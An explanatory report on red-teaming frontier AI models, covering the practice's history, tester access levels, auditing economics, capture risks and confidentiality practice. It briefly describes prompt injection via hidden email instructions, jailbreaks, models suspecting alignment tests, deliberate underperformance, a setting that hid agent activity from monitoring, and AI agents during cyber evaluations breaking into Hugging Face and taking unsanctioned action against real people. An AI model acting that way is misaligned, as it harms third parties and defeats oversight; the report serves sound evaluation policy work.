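# Red-teaming frontier AI models as a safety role

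## What red-teaming a frontier model means and who does it

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it as an adversary would, to find its faults before a real adversary does. A red team is the people who carry out the attack, or the AI systems they direct. This report covers the red-teaming of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train and release these models. A red team may look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, or for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It may also examine how the model itself behaves, for instance whether it deceives the people it works for. A finding is a specific fault or risk that the team reports with evidence.

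Much of this work happens before release, and testers get access that ordinary users never have. The developer grants that access and usually decides how long it lasts. It also often has a conflict of interest, because it would prefer that the testers find nothing.

### From war games to language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The idea is older than the name, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teams to the Devil's Advocate, the Catholic official who argued against proposed saints. In 1997 the National Security Agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks.

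Computer security then took up the practice. WTOP (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems. Security people often distinguish this from a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system and its defenders know to expect them. A red team imitates a particular adversary and may arrive unannounced. In both cases the system's owner authorises the attack and receives the report, and that arrangement carried over into AI.

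When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). But some developers were already doing it. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from an industry body of AI developers, describes how Google DeepMind used a language model to attack a chatbot version of its Gopher model. The attacking model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the harmful replies. The method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive responses.

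The move from networks to models made red-teaming more a matter of judgement. An intruder either gets into a network or does not, but testers have to decide whether a model's answer amounts to a danger. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called the practice "more art than science". In its contribution to the same paper, it argues that one alarming answer is not enough to cause harm in the world, because a would-be attacker needs precise and reliable help across many subtasks.

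Official definitions of red-teaming leave many questions unanswered. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that the order's wording left open who should take part, what resources they should have, how they should report their findings, and whether red-teaming was enough by itself. They thought that offering such a vague activity as an answer to every regulatory worry verged on "security theater".

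OpenAI defines red-teaming more narrowly. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it uses the term for stress-testing particular safeguards and has other names for measuring dangerous abilities and for open-ended probing by specialists. The broader definition is more useful for judging the role, since the tester needs the developer's permission either way.

### How a model reaches release

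A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data. It then trains the model to be a useful assistant or agent and to refuse some requests, partly by rewarding outputs that score well. During training, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints, and its staff may start using one long before the public release. The developer also adds filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and rules about who may hold an account as further safeguards. At release, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain.

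Testers can come in at any of these points, which affects what they can learn. The Frontier Model Forum paper also describes Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, an early product built on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw model, without any of Microsoft's protections, to see what could go wrong. Later, more than 50 people attacked the nearly finished product in weekly rounds, with the protections in place, and still found new risks. Neither kind of test can replace the other, because the first shows what the model can do and the second shows whether the protections hold.

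For the same reason, OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers its models both with and without safeguards. Some testers have used "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, however harmful. These models make elicitation easier, which means drawing out the most a model can do so that a test does not understate its abilities. Some testers have also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, which may show that it is underperforming on purpose. A tester with black-box access sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. White-box access goes further than all of these kinds of access by adding the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its internal activity.

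A persistent complaint about outside testing is that it happens too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives several reasons why this is inadequate. A model can do damage inside the company before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot judge from a checkpoint. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before there was a final checkpoint to test.

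Testers who get access late also tend to get limited access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single, capped connection to the model with other testers and reach the cap before they can finish a large evaluation. Testers who start early have a different problem, because the version they attack may not be the one the public gets.

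### Benchmarks, red-teaming and audits

People use "evaluation" for all three of these activities, and the differences affect how much a result can support.

A benchmark, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so anyone can compare models' scores. A red team doesn't follow a fixed set of tasks. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, taught them to jailbreak its models, and had them probe for help that a malicious person could use. The experts found that the models sometimes produced detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but more often in some. Red-teaming can also lead to benchmarks, as it did when Anthropic built repeatable tests from what the experts had learned.

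The freedom that lets a red team find something unexpected also makes it hard to interpret a report that the team found nothing. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises and noticed that testers on a time limit sometimes kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks could go untried. Readers can at least learn from a low benchmark score what the model failed to do, whereas a red team's failure to find problems may reflect its hours and expertise more than the model.

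An audit examines an organisation's claims or conduct, and people outside the organisation rely on the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, did something close to an audit in 2026 when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. That part covered the risk of catastrophe from Claude models automating research and development. METR assessed a written argument, whereas a red team would have attacked the model. It published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, with an appendix on the differences.

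METR's staff tested GPT-4 and Claude before release, and some people took this for an audit. In May 2024 METR replied that it should not be considered to have audited either model. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies. No one had formally expected its results to inform the decision to release. It also lacked enough access for a proper evaluation. The GPT-4 testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not train the model further to see what it might become capable of, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the released version had improvements relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

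So a reader who saw an outside tester's name in the system card and took it to mean an audit would have wrongly believed both that someone independent had checked the product and that the tester was free to object in public. The confusion can also make people less open with a red team. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning by Wood and Duggan, about red-teaming in general, that people who mistake it for an audit may share less about their vulnerabilities.

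The distinction now matters for legislation. California and dozens of countries want evaluators to conduct mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks talk of audits is ahead of the science. She points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. On that view, most outside testers are still closer to researchers than to auditors.

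### Who the testers are

**The developer's own team** is paid by the developer, which also gives it access to the model and receives its report. In-house testers can work on a model throughout its development and take problems straight to the people able to fix them, as Microsoft's testers did each week with Bing Chat. The public sees what the developer chooses to put in the system card or a paper. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises and found published, specific examples of the harmful behaviour for only three.

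**Experts the developer hires.** OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists for GPT-4, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, and summarised their results in its system card. For GPT-5, it asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much the model would help a novice. The developer again controls access, is the main reader of the results, and ordinarily pays for the work. Crowdworkers paid by the hour also belong in this group, though they get less time and usually more basic access to the model.

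Consulting firms have begun similar work on a much larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works within the developer's premises and systems for a period. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, so it has two commercial ties to the company it will test.

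**Independent organisations** bring their own methods and have their own reputations to protect. Besides METR and SecureBio, they include Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo described itself as concerned with deceptively aligned AI, meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' goals (Apollo Research, 2024). In November 2026, Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

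Outside assessors have different sources of funding. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, regardless of the result, and some decline. METR is funded by donations, including money from the UK government's institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies supply. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes complaints about personal and career links between METR's staff and the developers, and the reply that such links are hard to avoid in a small research community.

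Developers still decide who gets access to their models, and they have often been the first to read assessors' findings. Under terms OpenAI published in 2025, assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Such controls may be loosening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) puts the team at six people and reports that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. OpenAI followed in November with its own embedded programme, for Apollo, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire. Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry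 it won't be enough*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models at public expense. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the 2023 executive order. Christina Knight told Lawfare that the order called for regulation industry by industry but for more research on the underlying models. Because they are publicly funded, the institutes don't depend on developers for income, but they do depend on them for access. The US process was still voluntary in September 2026. The institutes' reports go to officials and the developer, and the government decides what to release to the public.

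All four kinds of tester need a developer to give them access, and a developer can do so without changing anything in response to their findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title. OpenAI reports that outside reviewers led it to change how it estimated the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released a different model without them. The test of red-teaming as a safety role is whether developers delay, alter or withhold models because of what red teams find, and whether the public learns things that developers would not otherwise have disclosed.

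## Theory: how a tester's incentives differ from a developer's

A developer and its testers can both want to find real faults in a model and still disagree about what should happen next. Economists who study financial auditing have worked on a similar problem for decades, and their ideas apply to red-teaming with some changes.

### What each side gains and loses

The developer has good reason to want accurate warnings, because an undetected fault can cost far more than a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that the Hugging Face break-in "temporarily slowed model development" and caused its research great cost and delay.

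But the developer also has a release date to meet, secrets to keep and a reputation to protect. Charnock and colleagues describe what it may fear from testers who work inside the company. The testers may learn proprietary methods, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. They may discover that a monitoring system failed after the company had assured the public that it worked. A court may also order the company to hand over their notes, as a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as testing is voluntary, developers that agree to it take on risks that their rivals can avoid by refusing.

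A developer that considered only its own interests would usually want testers to find every fault, tell no one else, and leave it to decide what to fix. The public would also want to know about the faults, especially the ones the developer chose not to fix. Their interests therefore conflict more over reporting faults than over finding them. Shortly before a launch, though, the developer may prefer that nobody looks too hard, because if it learns of a serious fault it must either delay or explain later why it didn't.

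A tester wants findings because its job is to produce them and its reputation depends on them. But it also needs money, wants the developer to invite it back, and may have staff who want to work for the developer one day. These other incentives mostly encourage it to be lenient with the developer.

Testers also have incentives to exaggerate. Frightening findings attract attention and may please donors who already think AI is very dangerous. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism. This philanthropic movement has funded much of the work on existential risk from AI. Bak-Coleman's main complaint is that the network also has close ties to the AI industry. A single tester could therefore feel pressure both to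 exaggerate risks and to understate them.

Funding from a developer's competitor could also encourage a tester to report harsh findings. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) acknowledges in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

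### Finding, reporting and acting

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring audit quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions. DeAngelo's definition requires both skill and candour, because an auditor who finds a breach but doesn't report it provides no more protection than one who misses it.

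DeAngelo's full wording, quoted in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), refers to the "market assessed" probability, meaning what outsiders believe the auditor would do. A developer can therefore benefit from a tester's good reputation even after the tester has become lenient, until people notice.

Red-teaming needs a third factor. An auditor's warning can do its work by scaring investors, but a model stays as it was until someone retrains it, adds a filter or postpones its release. This gives:

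chance that a fault leads to action = P(find) × P(report, once found) × P(act, once reported)

In an example with invented numbers, an embedded tester has a 0.9 chance of finding a certain serious fault. Its agreement limits what it may publish, so if it finds the fault, the chance that it reports it is 0.4. The chance that someone acts on the report is 0.5, so the chance that the fault is found, reported and acted on is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. An outsider with only the public version of the model has a 0.4 chance of finding the fault but a 0.95 chance of reporting it, which gives 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.19. Deeper access more than doubles the chance of finding the fault, but the limits on publication cancel out the gain.

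There is good reason to think the embedded tester is more likely to find flaws. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that a METR employee found while working inside Anthropic, where changing one setting could hide an AI agent's activity from the company's monitoring. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Apollo Research argues more generally for employee-level access, but it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

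The low reporting figure is more debatable, because it counts only public reports. An embedded tester normally tells the developer everything it finds, and the developer may fix some faults that the public never hears about. Suppose the developer acts on 30% of the faults it learns about only in private. The embedded tester's total becomes 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.34. If the outsider also tells the developer about the few faults it does not publish, its total rises to about 0.20. With these numbers, the embedded tester has the higher total if the developer acts on more than about 2% of the faults reported only in private.

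The public still learns slightly less from the embedded tester, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. So limits on publication reduce public knowledge, but they may not reduce repairs much. That depends largely on how many faults a developer would fix if nobody outside the company knew about them.

These averages treat all faults alike, but a developer has most reason to hold back the worst ones, so a tester that publishes 90% of its findings may still omit the most important ones. The formula also covers only real faults. False alarms waste the developer's time and make people less likely to act on the next report, so a tester that exaggerates eventually lowers the third factor.

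### The price of future access

A tester may be reluctant to report a problem even if no contract forbids it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of independent audits for AI companies, warns that an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

Suppose a tester has a finding that the developer does not want published. Publishing it is worth B to the tester now, counting reputation and the good it may do. Publishing also raises the chance of losing access by q, and future access is worth V. A tester that considers only these things will publish if B is greater than q × V.

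The table uses invented numbers and a finding worth 10 to the tester.

| Situation | q | V | Expected loss (q × V) | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access, which the developer can withdraw | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | No |
| A contract makes access hard to withdraw | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Independent money replaces the developer's fees | 0.20 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Embedded access, which the developer can withdraw | 0.20 | 200 | 40 | No |
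| Embedded access with independent money | 0.20 | 140 | 28 | No |

Guaranteed access reduces q. Independent funding reduces V, because losing access no longer means losing income, but it cannot reduce V to zero if the tester needs the developer's models to do its work. METR, for instance, takes no money from AI companies but relies on free access to their models. The last two rows show that better access can make a tester more likely to find a fault but less likely to report it, because the access is worth more and the tester has more to lose by publishing.

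This can happen without any threat, because q is the tester's own guess about how the developer will react. The tester can also publish a milder version of the finding. Suppose vaguer wording lowers the finding's value from 10 to 6 but cuts q to 0.05. With ordinary access, the blunt version leaves the tester 10 worse off than silence, and the mild version leaves the tester 1 better off. Under this model, muted reports should therefore be more common than outright suppression, and they are harder for a reader to detect.

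A real guarantee has to bind the developer, and public promises may not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's November agreements fell short of the employee-level access that CEO Sam Altman had pledged in September. Legislation can also leave a gap. Illinois will require large developers to retain an outside auditor every year from 2028. This guarantees access for some auditor, but one that fears being replaced the next year still has a reason to be gentle.

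*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this choice away from the developer. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but it could not pick a friendlier one. In the model, this brings q close to zero. The evaluator would depend on the administrator instead, so the administrator's independence would matter a great deal. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

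Outsiders who have no agreement with the developer also face some constraints. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. A safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to sue or suspend people who test its models in good faith.

Reputation works against all of this. In another 1981 paper, DeAngelo considered auditors who bid below cost to win a client and expect to earn the money back in later years. By Simunic and Stein's account, DeAngelo argued that these future earnings give the client bargaining power, because the auditor loses them if the client leaves. But an auditor with many clients would lose much more if it got caught cheating for one of them, so its other clients act as a "collateral bond" for its honesty.

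Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, objecting that nobody had shown that auditing has the learning curve the argument relies on. They also described another reason reputation might work, from Simunic's research with Dopuch. Honest managers may want a strict auditor because investors will then believe them. A developer that wants the public's trust could likewise gain from choosing a tough red team.

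There is some evidence that auditors' concern for their reputation can outweigh their dependence on fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors were stricter with larger clients, whereas dependence on fees alone would predict leniency. Among companies at risk of failure, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. In a wider sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers room to manipulate earnings.

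It's uncertain whether the same would hold for red teams. A tester of frontier models can work with only a handful of developers, so losing one does it serious harm. The other developers may not mind that a tester is lenient. And reputation protects the public only if people eventually discover a tester's failures. When an audited company collapses, investors can go back to the auditor's report, but a finding that a red team played down may never become public if the evidence stays inside the developer.

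### Routes to capture

Capture means that a tester's choices or conclusions come to serve the interests of the developer whose model it is testing. This can happen without dishonesty on either side and can start before the tester has seen the model.

The developer usually chooses the tester. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review is at the bottom, then another team in the same chain of command, then a separate organisation that the company pays. The top grade goes to an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. The paper places most outside audits of algorithms on the third level. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another.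 The risk to the agencies' reputations did not prevent the failure.

A developer can get a similar result from an honest tester by choosing when testing takes place. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who can invite testers at any time may invite them when it expects good results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation of the market for AI evaluations with a related option, listed under evaluator capture, in which a developer can submit several versions and keep the best score. The simulation does not include the evaluator's reputation, so it cannot show whether reputation would limit this practice.

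A narrow scope and a short deadline make testers less likely to find faults. If the developer asks only about biological weapons, the tester may never discover that the model deceives its users. Charnock and colleagues argue that a fixed end date also discourages testers from investigating unexpected findings, because they might not finish the planned work. A tester's report can therefore be accurate but miss the most important fault.

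How testers are paid affects what they report more than what they find. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar embedded evaluators from accepting any reward that depends on their findings and from having other significant business with the developer. These rules would remove the crudest incentives, but a tester paid a flat fee still has a reason to want the next contract. Paying for each fault would encourage testers to exaggerate, so Kalkar and colleagues oppose extra pay for finding more failures. They also think evaluators should not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate.

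Review before publication may be needed to correct errors and protect secrets, but it also lets the developer argue over every unfavourable sentence with a tester who wants to work with it again. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could include an exit clause letting the developer withdraw before the findings are published. If developers used such clauses mainly when the findings were bad, the published reports would give too favourable a picture, even if every one of them was true.

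Individual testers have more at stake when evaluators and developers hire from each other. Bak-Coleman criticises the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, because its checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't cover recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

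Cooling-off periods are a common remedy. In the US, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues support similar rules for AI evaluators but warn that they would make recruitment harder. They think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would go too far, because so few people have the necessary expertise. Such a strict rule would protect the reporting of flaws, but testers would find fewer of them.

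Friendship is the hardest influence to regulate. People do not like to embarrass colleagues they see every day, and METR has acknowledged the pull of its working relationships with developers. People who think alike also tend to overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and have similar views about the risks of AI.

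Suppose, as an invented example, that the developer's own team and an outside tester each miss a certain fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss it 12% of the time. The outside tester adds much less protection in the second case, even if equally skilled and honest. *Who Audits Whom* makes a similar argument about AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditor and the system it audits run on the same underlying model, they are likely to have the same blind spots.

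### The case for a cooperative relationship

Working closely with a developer can still be the better choice for a tester. Under voluntary arrangements, a developer may refuse access to a tester that insists on publishing everything. The alternative to an embedded tester with some restrictions is then an outsider who sees very little, and the earlier example suggests that the embedded tester could easily do more good.

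Much of what a tester needs to know isn't written down. Charnock and colleagues argue that the people who build and run safety systems can explain how those systems work in practice, point out gaps they see, and answer questions as they come up. When the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they asked how the company had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of records. OpenAI agreed to more visits, and a planned two days of work on site became six. An openly hostile tester might have received only the original data. Employees may also tell a trusted tester about problems they haven't raised with their managers.

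Cooperation can also speed up repairs. A tester with access to the developer's systems can report a fault on the day it appears and then try to break the fix under realistic conditions. If the tester published first, attackers could use the fault while the developer was still fixing it. Cooperation also helps after an incident, because the tester already knows the systems and has legal agreements in place.

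Some secrecy also protects the public. A report that included a working jailbreak, or the missing steps for making a weapon, could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. But this justifies withholding only the method, since the public can usually learn that a fault exists and how serious it is without learning how to exploit it. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would also send the full report to an oversight body, so that the developer is not the only one who knows what it contains.

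This is a strong case for keeping methods private and briefly delaying publication while the developer makes repairs, but a much weaker one for letting the developer decide whether the public ever hears about a fault. A tester can be on friendly terms with the developer's engineers and still have the right to publish on a fixed date. Cooperation is more worrying when the developer can end it as soon as it dislikes a finding.

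### How the theory could turn out to be wrong

Several of these claims can be tested. If deeper access raises the chance of finding faults, testers who have it should find faults that others miss in the same model. If outsiders find nearly as many, embedding testers serves the public poorly, because it makes them somewhat less candid and uncovers few extra faults.

The access model predicts that testers who publish unwelcome findings will lose access more often than those who don't. If developers keep inviting back their harshest critics, then q is close to zero and the model explains very little. It would also count against the model if testers who depend on a developer described the same faults as bluntly as testers who don't. And if it matters how testers are chosen and who pays them, changing these arrangements should change what testers report even when the facts stay the same. An experiment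 with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this.

Developers who use redactions to protect the public would mostly remove methods and technical details, while those protecting themselves would remove more material that is embarrassing but harmless to publish. If testers exaggerated their findings, other testers would fail to reproduce the most alarming results.

The main difficulty is that unpublished findings leave no public trace. A mild report could mean that the model is safe, the tester was weak or the tester held back. Developers may also invite testers when they expect their models to do well, so comparing reports on different models can mislead. Better evidence would come from testing models in which experimenters have planted faults, or from having several testers examine the same model separately. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed more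 than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements, which would make some of these comparisons possible.

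## Published methods: what testers do with early access

Developers usually decide which dangers to look for before outside testers see a new model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign in four steps: OpenAI picks testers to suit its goals, chooses which versions of the model they will get, gives them tools and instructions, and turns their findings into repeatable tests. OpenAI's own teams set the first priorities because they know the model best, and the outside experts can then add to these priorities or make them more specific.

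### Choosing threats and testers

For each area of testing, OpenAI prefers to start with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, similarly advises starting with the harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant may obey them because language models often fail to distinguish their user's data from commands. The harm might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

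Microsoft's team plays ordinary users, including people in distress, as well as attackers. It thinks a harmful answer is probably worse when nobody tried to provoke it. Testers can also rule out some attacks in advance. For example, a small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so there is little point in attacking it that way.

For national security risks, Anthropic asks specialists what currently stops people from doing serious harm. The specialists then devise tasks that would show whether a model can get someone past those barriers, according to the Frontier Model Forum brief.

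The choice of threats largely determines who should do the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage. Even unpaid testers therefore have a reason to avoid offending the developer.

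### What each kind of access makes possible

The developer and the testers then have to agree on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters. It places grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives testers a partial view of the model's internals or lets them train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Charnock is also the first author of the later work on embedded assessments.

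The table draws mainly on their taxonomy and on OpenAI's comparison of model versions.

| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Attacking the protections that real users meet, including account enforcement | The public already has the model, and safeguards may hide its abilities |
| A version without safeguards | Estimating what an attacker could do after getting past them | Shows nothing about how well the safeguards work |
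| Raw chain of thought | Telling inability from refusal or deliberate underperformance | Takes a lot of reading, and the reasoning may be ambiguous |
| Fine-tuning | Drawing out abilities that ordinary questions miss | The tester's data and methods could help an attacker if they leaked |
| Weights and internal activity | Searching for hidden behaviour directly | The greatest risk of theft |
| Training records | Predicting what the model may have learned, and aiming tests at it | Exposes trade secrets |
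| Staff interviews | Learning how people run the safeguards in practice | Depends on what staff know and are willing to say |

Interviews get little attention in published methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists them in its glossary among the evidence an assessment may use, alongside documents and reviews of the company's processes, but it doesn't explain how to conduct an interview.

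Reading a model's chain of thought can give testers reason to doubt answers they would otherwise accept. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that a high score might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples.

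Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels and match them to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

- **Access Level 1 (best practice)** is black-box access with limited information. It includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chains of thought and the ability to switch filters off. The paper considers it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
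- **Access Level 2 (state of the art)** adds fine-tuning, the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and details of the developer's own evaluations. It is meant for models with much greater abilities than their predecessors.
- **Access Level 3 (more innovative)** adds white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports. It would suit a model whose release depends on the results.

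The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, which is the Code's figure for most evaluations, and the third allows more. The authors matched the levels to the Code using their own reading of its text, which they call open to interpretation. They think developers could offer Level 2 now. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

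A main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability and the testers miss it. A tester with black-box access can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the techniques the tester uses. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only if they think to check for it. More time and information can also reduce false positives, because testers can rerun a worrying result before reporting it. Experiments are needed to show whether deeper access improves detection in practice.

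Deeper access also creates security risks. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one might unintentionally carry a developer's know-how to its next client. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and reading rooms, and logging what testers do. These measures take staff time, and the researchers suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with the evaluators.

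The model under test can itself be a security risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 that gave AI agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It found that the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which locks and confidentiality agreements for human testers would not have prevented.

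### How testers keep secrets

In February 2026, METR published an unusually concrete account of its precautions. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR, and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can see its outputs. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is.

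Many of the precautions deal with small slips. A meeting title on a screen outside a room can give away a client. So can telling a journalist that METR does not have access to some model, because a later refusal to answer the same kind of question would suggest that it does have access. New staff practise answering mock questions. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets well.

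The policy also lets staff point out that a developer's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but any comment about a developer must rest only on public information. Outside official communications, staff should avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that no lab is close to some ability. These rules make sense because an informed person's casual remark can reveal a secret. But they also prevent the people who know most about a developer's failings from hinting at them, so the public depends on what METR may include in its formal reports.

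### Probing and elicitation

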